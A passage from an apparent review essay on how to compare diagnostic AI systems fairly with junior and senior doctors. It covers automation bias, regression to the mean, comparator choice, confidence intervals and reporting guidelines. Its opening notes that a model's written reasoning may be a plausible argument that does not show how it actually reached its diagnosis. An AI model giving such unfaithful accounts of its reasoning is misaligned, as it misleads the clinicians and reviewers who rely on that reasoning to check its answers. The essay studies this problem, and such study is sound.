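Many AI models write out their reasoning before or alongside a diagnosis. This text may not show how the model reached its answer, because a model can write a plausible argument for an answer it reached in some other way. Readers may still take it as a record of the model's reasoning because it looks like the transcript of a doctor thinking aloud. *Automating Expert-Level Medical Reasoning Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where a model gave a correct answer with flawed reasoning, and another where a model correctly identified a patient's pneumonia as a bacterial infection caught in hospital but chose the wrong bacterium.

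Zhou and colleagues scored reasoning by how many steps it shared with an explanation written by experts. A model that writes little can do badly on this measure even if it diagnoses well. AI judges' scores correlated well with human experts' scores when the judges could see the experts' explanation (0.68 to 0.87), but poorly when they couldn't (0.01 to 0.27).

Doctors also disagree about what good reasoning looks like. In *Prompting language influences diagnostic reasoning and accuracy of large language models* (Bazoge, Corvellec and colleagues, 2026), two physicians scored five models' answers to 180 vignettes. Their agreement was 0.61 for the final diagnosis but only 0.12 for the differential, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was low partly because both physicians gave the best model, o3, nearly full marks, which left few real differences to agree on.

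In the Johannesburg study, Bassett and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the models' scores for reasoning and for diagnosis. Good reasoning may lead to good diagnoses, but scorers who know the right answer may also give higher marks to arguments that reach it. In either case, the reasoning score adds little information to the diagnosis score.

None of these scores shows whether the written reasoning produced the answer. Researchers can test this by changing a detail in the case and checking whether the explanation mentions it. If a model switches its diagnosis from a virus to malaria because of a trip to Nigeria, but its explanation mentions only the fever and cough, the explanation has left out the deciding factor. Using a text search, Nadkarni and Omar found that 59% of explanations mentioned the added detail when it was present, but they did not report this separately for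 answers that the detail had changed. Researchers could also alter a step in the written reasoning and check whether the model's answer changes.

### Transferring the distracting-finding experiment

Premature closure in a doctor often means asking fewer questions or skimming later information. A language model that receives a whole case at once can't do either, because it processes all the text before writing the first word of its answer. It can still give later findings too little weight, or state a diagnosis early in its answer and then argue for it, but we can't tell from a wrong final answer alone which of these happened. Premature closure in the ordinary sense applies better to an AI system that has to request information, as MAI-DxO did, and can decide when to stop.

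Al Essa and colleagues' experiment could be repeated with AI models, using new cases that no model could have seen in training. Each case would still have three versions, with the distracting finding at the beginning, at the end or absent. In some runs, the model would receive the whole case at once. In others, it would receive the history, examination and test results in turn and give the probability of each disease after every stage, with its earlier answers either visible or removed. In a third set of runs, the model would choose what to ask and when to stop.

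| Result | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| Accuracy falls by the same amount wherever the finding appears | The model gives the finding too much weight, but its position doesn't matter |
| An early finding does more harm, but only when earlier answers are visible | The model's earlier answers influence its later ones |
| An early finding does more harm even when the whole case arrives at once | The order of the text affects the diagnosis, which it should not do under Bayesian updating |
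| The model requests less information after an early distracting finding | It stops too soon, which is the closest match to premature closure in doctors |
| Accuracy doesn't fall | The model weighs the finding correctly, or ignores all findings of that kind |

To separate the two explanations in the last row, researchers would need matching cases in which the striking detail points to the right disease. A model that always ignored an old cancer would do very well on patients like the lawyer with cirrhosis but miss every patient whose cancer had returned.

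Junior and senior doctors should diagnose the same cases, with the same information released at each stage. The cases must also be neither too easy nor too hard for the doctors or the models. In Nadkarni and Omar's comparison, the strongest models got almost all the cases right without the detail, so the cases were too easy for them. Al Essa and colleagues' cases were too hard for their students.

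## Whether junior doctors gain more than senior doctors from AI help

A doctor who gets a suggestion from an AI system still has to decide whether to accept it. Junior doctors will therefore gain more than senior doctors only if they make more mistakes that the AI system would avoid and can also tell good advice from bad. The second condition is harder to meet, because spotting a wrong suggestion takes knowledge that junior doctors are still acquiring. For this reason, *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study with GPs, suggests that AI tools may suit senior or specialist clinicians better.

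### Gains in reading images

In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020), Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler asked 302 people to choose between seven diagnoses for pictures of skin lesions. More than half were dermatologists, and most of the others were residents or GPs. They diagnosed each picture alone, then saw an image-recognition system's probability for each diagnosis and could change their answer. Average accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0%. The improvement probably didn't come just from looking twice, because accuracy did not improve when participants instead saw only the probability of cancer or a set of similar pictures.

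Less experienced participants gained more from AI help, but the correlation between experience and gain was only −0.18, so experience accounted for about 3% of the variation in gain. Participants with more than ten years' experience gained about 13 percentage points when they were unsure of their first answer and nothing when they were confident. Only 15 participants had that much experience, and the researchers inferred confidence from how quickly people answered.

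*Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, which pooled 12 studies, found that AI help produced the smallest gains among dermatologists and the largest among other clinicians, such as primary care providers. But many GPs are senior doctors, so this is better evidence about the effect of specialist knowledge than about the effect of seniority. Part of the gain may come from a lower threshold for calling a lesion cancerous. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* reports that generalists detected 92.5% of cancers with AI help, up from 64.6% without it, but also raised more false alarms. Expert dermatologists' detection rate rose only from 84.2% to 86.3%, with no increase in false alarms.

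Research on fractures includes more junior doctors. According to *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, trainees and other less experienced readers generally gained the most, which narrowed but did not close the gap with experts. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* found a similar tendency, but many of the experience groups it compared had only one reader.

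### Who follows wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to favour suggestions from automated systems. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a rating said to be from an AI system. The first ten ratings were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The last two columns of the table below, calculated from the published results, show how accurate each group would be if the system were wrong 5% or 30% of the time.

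| Radiologists | Correct after right advice | Correct after wrong advice | Overall, if 5% of advice is wrong | Overall, if 30% is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% | 76.7% | 61.7% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% | 78.5% | 64.4% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% | 80.5% | 71.3% |

The very experienced radiologists averaged more than 15 years' experience, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). The inexperienced radiologists did almost as well as them when the AI's advice was right, but were 26 points behind when it was wrong. The overall gap would therefore be about 4 points with a system that is rarely wrong and about 10 with one that is often wrong, unless the radiologists noticed its mistakes and began to trust it less. Every mammogram came with advice, so the experiment can't show how large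 the gap would have been without it.

Even the very experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating in more than half of the cases when the advice was wrong. When Tschandl and colleagues altered the system's probabilities to favour a wrong diagnosis, the typical participant's accuracy fell by 6.3 points, and every experience group was susceptible.

Wrong advice may mislead doctors partly by making them look less carefully. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists typically detected 71% of cancers, but only 39% when the AI system had missed them. They also spent less time looking at those cases. Al Essa and colleagues inferred a similar effect from students who read faster after a distracting finding.

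### Improvement that AI did not cause

Researchers often group doctors by their scores without AI and then check which group improved most with it. Because of regression to the mean, this can make the lowest-scoring doctors appear to benefit even if the AI is useless. Doctors with low scores have often been unlucky as well as less skilled, and their luck is unlikely to be as bad the second time.

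Suppose 100 doctors are equally skilled, and each has a 50% chance of diagnosing any case correctly. On a test of ten cases, about 17 will get three or fewer right, averaging 2.6, and about 17 will get seven or more right, averaging 7.4. Both groups should average 5 on the next ten cases. If researchers gave the doctors a useless AI system between the two tests, the low scorers would seem to gain 24 percentage points and the high scorers would seem to lose 24.

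In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) asked 140 radiologists to estimate the probability of up to 15 abnormalities on chest X-rays, with and without AI predictions. When they measured a radiologist's unaided error and benefit from AI on the same cases, each extra point of error was associated with about 0.36 points of extra benefit. The association was no longer statistically significant when they used separate cases for the two measurements.

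The same problem may affect *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology*, which tested 41 clinicians on skin lesions. With AI help, accuracy rose by 17% for the least competent group, 12% for the middle group and 6% for the most competent. If the researchers judged competency from the same unaided answers they used as the baseline, regression to the mean would exaggerate the difference between these gains. Regression could not explain why all three groups improved, since it should have lowered the top group's scores.

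Sorting doctors by rank or years of practice instead of by score largely avoids regression to the mean. But doctors may still do better the second time because they have thought about the case for longer or looked things up. McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, measured this kind of improvement. Twenty board-certified internists listed possible diagnoses for 302 difficult published cases, then revised their lists using either ordinary references alone or references plus AMIE, a Google language model. With AMIE, the correct disease entered 73 lists and dropped out of 11, a net gain of 62. With references alone, the net gain was 25, or about 40% as much. No junior doctors took part, so the experiment can't show whether they benefit more than senior doctors.

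In a 2026 trial called ALLIANCE, doctors' diagnostic accuracy improved as much without AI as with it. Knitza and colleagues gave three difficult rheumatology cases to 82 doctors in Germany and Norway. Half could use Prof. Valmed, a language-model system certified for medical use in the European Union, and half used their normal resources. According to Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026), accuracy rose from 22.2% to 33.3% with the system and from 23.3% to 35.0% without it. Without a control group, the 11-point gain would have looked like an effect of the software.

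MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) reports that doctors took an average of 94 seconds with the software and 206 seconds without it. The software by itself was right 33.3% of the time, so doctors with ordinary references had little accuracy to gain from it, whatever their rank. Doctors who used it were 57% confident on average, far above their accuracy. These results combine all 82 doctors, so they don't show whether junior doctors relied on the software more than senior doctors.

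### Language models with residents and attendings

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 26 attendings and 24 residents to work on up to six written cases using ordinary references, with or without GPT-4. Scores covered their reasoning as well as their final diagnoses. GPT-4 raised scores by an estimated 3 points for residents (confidence interval −6 to 11) and 0.5 points for attendings. Neither effect was statistically significant, and the trial was too small to detect a modest difference between the two effects.

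Residents and attendings also scored almost the same without GPT-4, with medians of 74% and 75%, so there was hardly a gap to narrow. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so both groups had a lot of room to improve, but access to it was not enough. Doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions, although *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial did not test these explanations.

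A newer trial with GPT-5 shows more clearly how doctors responded to advice. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants. Those who saw GPT-5's suggestions had the correct diagnosis among their top three in 57.5% of answers, compared with 37.2% for those without AI and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. Doctors corrected only 85 (48%) of the 178 answers in which they were wrong at first and GPT-5 was right.

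Bentegeac and colleagues found that the benefit of AI help did not differ significantly by experience or certification. However, only 11 participants were residents or interns, so the trial is weak evidence about junior doctors. Comparing doctors before and after AI help can also mislead. In this trial, the AI group scored only 25.4% before seeing the suggestions, well below the group without AI, perhaps because they put less effort into an answer they knew they could revise. They improved by 32 points after seeing the suggestions, but scored 20 points higher than the group without AI.

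Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, compared 27 intermediate and 15 senior orthopaedic doctors in China on 40 written cases. They left out junior doctors because more experienced doctors usually manage these rare diseases. After seeing an AI system's suggestions, the intermediate doctors improved from 42.2% to 68.8% and the senior doctors from 58.7% to 83.3%, so the gap between them narrowed by only about two percentage points. On the log-odds scale the senior doctors gained slightly more (1.26 against 1.11), but the difference in benefit was not statistically significant.

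The AI system was right in 90% of these cases. The intermediate doctors therefore had more to gain, but they closed only 56% of the gap between their first score and the system's, compared with 79% for the senior doctors. One likely reason is that the senior doctors were better at recognising a correct suggestion. But everyone diagnosed the same cases twice on the same day, and no group made both attempts without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from repeating the cases.

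*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* seems to show the opposite, that junior doctors gain more. It tested 28 doctors, seven at each of four levels of experience, on five cases of rare blood disease. Consultant haematologists did significantly better than doctors just out of residency before seeing a language model's suggestions, but the difference was no longer significant afterwards. The researchers conclude that AI eliminated the differences. But with only seven doctors per group, a sizeable difference could remain without being statistically significant.

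### What people learn from AI

These trials measured how well doctors diagnose with AI help, which doesn't show how well they would diagnose without it after months of regular use. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that students reasoned better with a language model, which doesn't show that they had learned to reason better.

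Tschandl and colleagues did measure learning, but from a lesson based on AI. Their image-recognition system was unusually good at diagnosing pigmented actinic keratoses, which are patches of skin damaged by the sun. It relied more on the surrounding skin for this diagnosis than for others, whereas people tend to look only at the patch. The researchers taught 189 medical students to check the surrounding skin for sun damage, and the students' accuracy on these keratoses rose from 32.5% to 47.3%.

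Accuracy across all seven diagnoses rose by only about four points, mostly because of the keratoses, so the students seem to have learned the specific clue. This fits the Brazilian experiment in which residents improved after studying the findings that distinguish similar diseases. But the students took the second test soon after the lesson, and they had not used the AI system. To find out whether regular use helps or harms junior doctors' own skill, researchers would have to randomly assign some to train with AI and then test everyone without it.

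### Rank and measured skill as predictors

Yu and colleagues tested whether experience predicts which radiologists benefit from AI. They used years of practice, specialisation in chest radiology and previous use of AI tools to divide the radiologists into those expected to gain more and those expected to gain less. On a 100-point scale, AI reduced the average error by 0.07 points in the first group and 0.09 in the second. The half of the radiologists who benefited most improved by 0.47 points and the other half got worse by 0.36, but experience didn't predict which half a radiologist would be in.

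In Yu and colleagues' data, AI hardly improved the average radiologist's estimates, so there was little benefit for experience to predict. The quality of the AI's advice mattered more than experience. When the AI prediction was more than 80 points off, the radiologists' error grew by about 17 points. In the skin cancer study by Tschandl and colleagues, AI helped much more, and experience weakly predicted how much doctors benefited.

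Measured skill was no better than experience at predicting who would gain from AI help, but it was good at predicting who would be accurate with it. The radiologists with the smallest errors when working alone had an average error of about 8 points with AI on other cases, compared with about 15 for those with the largest errors. A hospital that wants to know which doctors will diagnose well with AI should therefore test their skill instead of relying on their rank. To find out which doctors AI will help, it has to test them with and without the system, on enough separate cases that the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

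## How to design a fair comparison between AI and doctors

A hospital might want an AI system to read X-rays before a doctor does, to offer second opinions, or to do the work of a specialist the hospital can't recruit. Each use depends on a different claim about the AI. To test a claim, researchers need a comparator that suits it, meaning the doctors they score the AI against and the conditions those doctors work under.

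| Claim | Comparator | Main result to measure |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can safely replace the first reader | Doctors who do the first reading now, at their usual speed and with the usual records | Missed disease and false alarms |
| The AI is useful as a second opinion | Similar doctors who get a colleague's opinion, or just more time | The treating doctor's final diagnosis |
| The AI is as good as a specialist | Specialists who regularly see the disease and can use their normal references | Whether the AI is worse by more than a margin set in advance |

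The emergency experiment by Brodeur and colleagues is closest to the second claim. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the experiment's senior authors, says the technology's most obvious use is to notice when a doctor is heading in the wrong direction. But the experiment compared the AI's list of diagnoses with other doctors' lists, and did not test whether the treating doctors would have changed their minds. In the kidney trial with GPT-5, doctors corrected only about half of the mistakes the AI could have helped them fix. To test a second opinion properly, researchers would have to randomly give treating doctors the AI's opinion, a colleague's opinion or neither, then count the errors each group corrected and introduced.

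The third claim needs a margin because failing to find a difference doesn't show that two groups are equal. If researchers decide in advance that the largest shortfall they would accept is 5 percentage points, the whole confidence interval for the difference has to lie above −5.

### Matching specialty, experience and working conditions

In a hypothetical study, 40 specialists, ten each in heart, lung, hormone and nervous diseases, all diagnose the same 100 cases, 25 from each field.

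| | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|
| All doctors, all cases | 57.5% |
| AI system | 70% |
| Doctors, cases in their own field | 80% |
| Doctors, cases in other fields | 50% |

The AI scored 12.5 points higher than the 40 specialists as a group, but 10 points lower than the specialists whose field matched the case. The company selling the AI could truthfully quote the first figure, but which figure matters more depends on how many patients reach the right specialist. If only half do, the doctors will average 65% and the AI will do better. If two thirds do, the doctors and the AI will do equally well. Researchers should therefore report both figures and find out how often the hospital sends patients to the right specialist.

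The advantage of a matching specialty can be much smaller than this. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and students write and solve cases. On 166 cases, specialists in the relevant field were right 66.3% of the time and other users 63.9%. With so few cases, the true difference could be about 10 points above or below the observed 2.4. The platform also tagged each case with several specialties, so some "matched" specialists may not have had much relevant knowledge.

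In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, published by You Can Know Things, Kristen Panthagani, who is training in emergency medicine, objects to the choice of doctors in the Boston experiment. The two doctors were internists, who rarely have to diagnose patients from a triage note. Panthagani points out that they trailed the AI at the two stages that emergency doctors normally handle, but not at admission, when internists usually take over. The fuller records at admission could also explain this. Giving the same files to emergency doctors would help show which explanation is right.

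A doctor's specialty doesn't show how often they have seen a disease recently. Researchers should count each doctor's relevant cases from the past year, using hospital records where they can, because doctors' own estimates may be unreliable.

The doctors' working conditions should also match the claim being tested. If the claim is that patients would be better off with the AI, the doctors should have their usual references, colleagues and time. Doctors in Microsoft's test scored higher when they could use references. If researchers want to compare what doctors and an AI know without help, they can forbid references, but then the AI shouldn't be able to search either. Removing the time limit may not be enough to make doctors work as they would on a ward, because a volunteer with no real patient to worry about may give up sooner. Nori and colleagues let doctors take as long as they liked, and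 the doctors spent about 12 minutes on each very difficult case.

Giving the AI and the doctor the same file takes away the doctor's advantage of being able to examine and question the patient. It can also give the AI the results of other people's work. In the Boston experiment, even the triage record included the nurse's presumptive diagnosis. Rodman told Narang that language models are good at using information that a doctor has already selected, but not at other parts of diagnosis, such as examining a patient or phoning people who might know more. Identical files can test whether the AI or the doctor interprets a record better. To test whether an AI can replace a doctor, researchers should let the doctor see the patient and give the AI only the information that would exist without that doctor.

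### One doctor or a group

Doctors often discuss difficult patients with each other, so Nori and colleagues ask whether AI should compete with individual doctors or with hospital teams. Barnett and colleagues' main experiment shows how much this choice can matter. For each of 1,572 cases, they compared one randomly chosen person with groups made up from nine others. The cases were solved by 2,069 users, of whom 59% were residents or fellows, 21% attendings and 20% medical students.

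The group members never spoke to each other. A computer gave one point to each person's first diagnosis, half a point to their second and a third of a point to their third, then added up the points for each disease. Suppose one doctor puts pneumonia first, another heart failure and a third asthma, but all three put a blood clot in the lungs second. The clot gets 1.5 points and the other diseases get one each, so the clot becomes the group's first diagnosis even though no doctor put it first.

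| Who made the diagnosis | Correct disease among the top three |
|---|---|
| One person | 62.5% |
| Group of two | about 75% |
| Group of five | about 80% |
| Group of nine | 85.6% |

Seniority made little difference to accuracy. Individual attendings were right 63.9% of the time, residents and fellows 65.5%, and students 55.8%. Groups of nine without any attendings scored 82.1%, which was not significantly different from the other groups of nine. On cases where individual specialists in the relevant field scored 66.3%, pairs of doctors from other fields scored 77.7%. An AI that is more accurate than one specialist might therefore still be less accurate than two doctors from other fields.

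Extra guesses explain little of the groups' advantage. Combining lists could be unfair because a group still gets three guesses when compared with someone who lists only one disease. But when Barnett and colleagues used only each person's first diagnosis and the group's first choice, groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points. A bigger limitation is that the users were volunteers solving teaching cases, so groups might gain more or less on a ward.

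Groups do well because people tend to make different mistakes, while those who are right agree. If each of nine doctors independently has a 60% chance of diagnosing a case correctly, a majority will be right 73% of the time. The group does even better if the wrong answers are spread across several diseases, because the correct diagnosis can then win with fewer than five votes. However, if a misleading detail lowers each doctor's chance to 40% and leads all those who are wrong to choose the same disease, the majority will be right only 27% of the time. A panel may therefore be a weak comparator for AI on cases designed to mislead.

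*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) compared five language models with doctors on 2,133 cases from the same platform. The best model included the correct disease in its list of five in about 66% of cases, compared with 51% for the average doctor and 78% for groups of five doctors. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are long out of date, and a current one might beat the group as well. But with a 27-point gap between the average doctor and a group of five, an AI can do much better than the average doctor and still do worse than a small panel.

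In *Collective intelligence increases diagnostic accuracy in a general practice setting*, Blanchard, Herzog and Kämmer (2024) found that a group's most common diagnosis was right much more often than its most senior member's, so choosing the most senior person is not a good substitute for combining opinions. But a panel is a fair comparator only if patients could have one. Where a GP works alone at night, the AI should be compared with that GP, while an AI meant to replace a weekly case conference should have to beat the conference.

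### Choosing the patients

Published puzzles can show whether an AI can solve very hard cases, but they are weak evidence of its accuracy with ordinary patients. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* recommends taking consecutive patients over a set period from different kinds of hospitals and clinics. This stops researchers from picking cases that suit either the AI or the doctors.

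Even case collections meant to resemble practice can leave out many cases. Zöller and colleagues acknowledge that the platform's editors may have excluded very rare diseases and under-represented common, straightforward ones. The Johannesburg study by Bassett and colleagues used real patients, but excluded those whose cases were not complex enough or who had not had an essential test. Doctors might have their greatest advantage with those patients, for instance in deciding which test to order.

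Studying consecutive patients is a poor way to test diagnosis of rare diseases, though. If one patient in 200 has a particular disease, a study of 300 patients has a 22% chance of including nobody with it. Researchers can add patients with rare diseases, but they should report those results separately or weight them to match how common the diseases are.

Adding sick patients to a test can also make an AI's positive results look more trustworthy than they would be in a clinic. Suppose an AI detects 90% of patients with a disease and gives false alarms for 20% of those without it. If half of the test patients have the disease, 82% of its positive results will be correct. In a clinic where 5% of patients have it, only 19% of positive results will be correct. The detection and false alarm rates stay the same as long as the added patients resemble those in the clinic, so researchers should report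 both rates and how common the disease was in the test.

Published cases may also have been in the AI's training data. In their 2024 preprint, Brodeur and colleagues checked for this by splitting 143 *New England Journal of Medicine* cases into those published before and after o1-preview's training data ended. The model listed the correct disease in 79.8% of the earlier cases and 73.5% of the later ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. But judging by the percentages, only 34 of the cases were later ones. The 6-point difference therefore has a margin of error of about 17 points, and the check could have missed a substantial effect of memorisation.

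Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent of their 304 cases. Most of these 56 were published after the models' training data ended, and MAI-DxO did about as well on them as on the older cases. That is reassuring for the models they tested, but newer models may have seen the same 56 cases in training. It is safer to test on unpublished records of new patients and keep them private for the next test.

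### Deciding which diagnosis is correct

Laboratory examination of tissue can provide a very reliable reference diagnosis, especially for cancer. However, doctors usually take tissue only from patients they suspect have a serious disease. A comparison limited to those patients leaves out anyone whose disease no doctor suspected, so it could miss cases where an AI would have done better.

Following patients for several months can reveal some of those missed diseases. But many patients recover without anyone finding out what was wrong, and a treatment that works for several diseases doesn't show which one the patient had. Researchers therefore often ask a panel of senior doctors to study the full record and decide on a diagnosis.

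Judging diagnoses against those of a panel of senior doctors becomes circular when the AI is compared with other senior doctors, because they may make the same mistakes as the panel. Suppose the panel misdiagnoses 10 of 100 patients. An AI that diagnoses all 100 correctly will score 90%, while a senior doctor who makes the same 10 mistakes and no others will score 100%. Choosing more senior panel members may not solve this if they share the same training and habits.

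It is also better for the panel to agree on the reference diagnosis before seeing the diagnoses being compared, so that those diagnoses can't influence it. In Johannesburg, the first panels agreed on their own diagnosis before they looked at the ward's or an AI model's, but the senior panels that rechecked disputed cases saw the other diagnoses first.

The people who set the reference diagnosis should not also score the answers. In the Boston experiment, the same two attendings did both. Although the source of each list was disguised, they might have scored lists more generously if they matched their own view of the patient. Researchers can also report results separately for patients whose diagnosis has firm proof, such as a tissue sample, and for those whose diagnosis rests only on a panel's opinion. If the senior doctors score higher than the AI only in the second group, the reason may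 be that they agree with the panel, although the two groups of patients could also differ in other ways.

### What 76 patients can show

At triage in Boston, o1 was right about 67% of the 76 patients and the better of the two attendings about 55%. A rough 95% confidence interval for the 12-point difference treats the two scores as if they came from separate groups of patients:

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.67 × 0.33/76 + 0.55 × 0.45/76) ≈ 0.15

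The difference is therefore 12 points plus or minus 15, or anywhere from −3 to 27. This isn't enough to show that o1 was better than this attending. It would be enough to show o1 was no more than 5 points worse, if the researchers had chosen that margin in advance.

However, o1 and the attending diagnosed the same patients. A patient with a very obscure illness probably lowered both scores, so part of the uncertainty cancels out when we compare them. In a paired analysis, only patients whom one side got right and the other got wrong count towards the difference. If the AI alone was right about b patients out of n, and the doctor alone about c, then:

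margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

The AI was right about 51 patients and the attending about 42, so b must be 9 more than c. The two percentages don't reveal the actual numbers, but these are three possibilities:

| AI alone right | Doctor alone right | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 23 | 14 | 12 ± 15 |
| 14 | 5 | 12 ± 11 |
| 10 | 1 | 12 ± 8 |

In the first row, the AI's success on a patient is almost unrelated to the doctor's, so pairing doesn't help. In the other rows, they tend to fail on the same patients, so pairing makes the estimate more precise. Barnett and colleagues also used a paired test, adjusted for people who had solved more than one case.

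### Allowing for differences between doctors

Pairing makes the comparison with this attending more precise, but doesn't show how o1 would compare with attendings in general. The other attending correctly diagnosed 50% of the same patients, and a third attending might have scored 40% or 65%. Testing the same two on thousands more patients would measure their skill very accurately, but we would still know almost nothing about other attendings.

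Multi-reader, multi-case analysis allows for both kinds of uncertainty. Researchers use it mostly in radiology, where several readers each interpret the same set of scans, but *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* notes that versions of it also work for outcomes such as whether a disease was detected. When r doctors and one AI all diagnose the same n patients, a simple version is:

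variance of the difference = D/r + C/n + R/(r × n)

- D is how much doctors vary in their true accuracy.
- C is how much the gap between the AI and the average doctor varies from patient to patient.
- R is the remaining variation, such as when a doctor unexpectedly gets a particular patient right.

The margin of error is about 1.96 times the square root of this variance. The figures below assume that doctors' true accuracy has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points (D = 0.0064), and that C = 0.15 and R = 0.10.

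| Doctors | Patients | Margin of error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76 | ±15 |
| 2 | 1,000 | ±11 |
| 20 | 76 | ±10 |
| 20 | 300 | ±6 |

With these figures, adding 18 doctors helps more than adding 924 patients. The first two rows are also optimistic, because researchers don't know D in advance and can barely estimate it from two doctors.

Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for conclusions about readers in general. With fewer, they advise limiting the conclusions to the readers tested. They give an example based on a study that compared two kinds of MRI scan for detecting a torn aorta. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 in accuracy (where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), a study would need 170 patients with six readers or 213 with five. With three readers,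 even 2,000 patients would not be enough.

Researchers can instead limit their conclusions to the cases they used. Hillis and Schartz suggest this for comparing residents with qualified radiologists on too few cases to generalise, because it makes a difference between the groups easier to detect. But because of case specificity, such a result is weak evidence about which group is better at diagnosis in general.

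### What to report

Average accuracy can hide dangerous mistakes. Suppose 10 patients out of 100 have a life-threatening disease. An AI that diagnoses 85 patients correctly but misses four of those 10 may be worse for an emergency department than a doctor who diagnoses 80 correctly and misses none of the 10. Panthagani explains that emergency doctors deliberately list diseases that could kill the patient, even when a harmless one is more likely. If the test allows only five diagnoses, this sensible habit can lower their scores. Researchers should score dangerous misses separately and tell the doctors beforehand how they will do this.

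Current guidelines cover only part of what readers need to know about the doctors. STARD-AI is a reporting guideline for studies of how accurately AI systems diagnose. More than 240 people helped develop it, and it added or changed 18 items from the 2015 guideline (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025, *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence*). *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* covers how researchers selected patients, why they chose the reference diagnosis, and whether the people who set it had seen the AI's results. It also covers the experience of those who labelled the data and the expertise that users of the AI need. It has no item on the rank, years of practice or case volume of the doctors that the AI is compared with.

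DECIDE-AI, a *reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation* (2022) of AI systems that help doctors make decisions, is for studies in which doctors first try such a system on a small scale. The part of its checklist reproduced in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?* covers current standard practice, the intended users, the number of users and the main safety results. Describing standard practice should help readers judge whether the comparator is realistic, but studies also need to describe the doctors who took part.

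The table lists what researchers should add about the doctors and their results.

| What to report | Detail needed | Closest STARD-AI item |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Number of junior and senior doctors, with separate results for each | None for comparison doctors |
| Years | Years since qualifying and since finishing specialist training | None for comparison doctors |
| Specialty | Each doctor's field, and results on cases inside and outside it | None for comparison doctors |
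| Relevant case volume | Patients seen in the past year with the disease or a similar one | None for comparison doctors |
| Conditions | Time, references, colleagues, and the information each side received | Information available to those using the AI |
| Spread of individual scores | Every doctor's score, as well as the average and its confidence interval | Variability and precision of accuracy |
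| Severity of misses | Dangerous diseases missed by each side, and false alarms | Analysis of errors |
| Calibration | Each side's stated confidence in every diagnosis | None |
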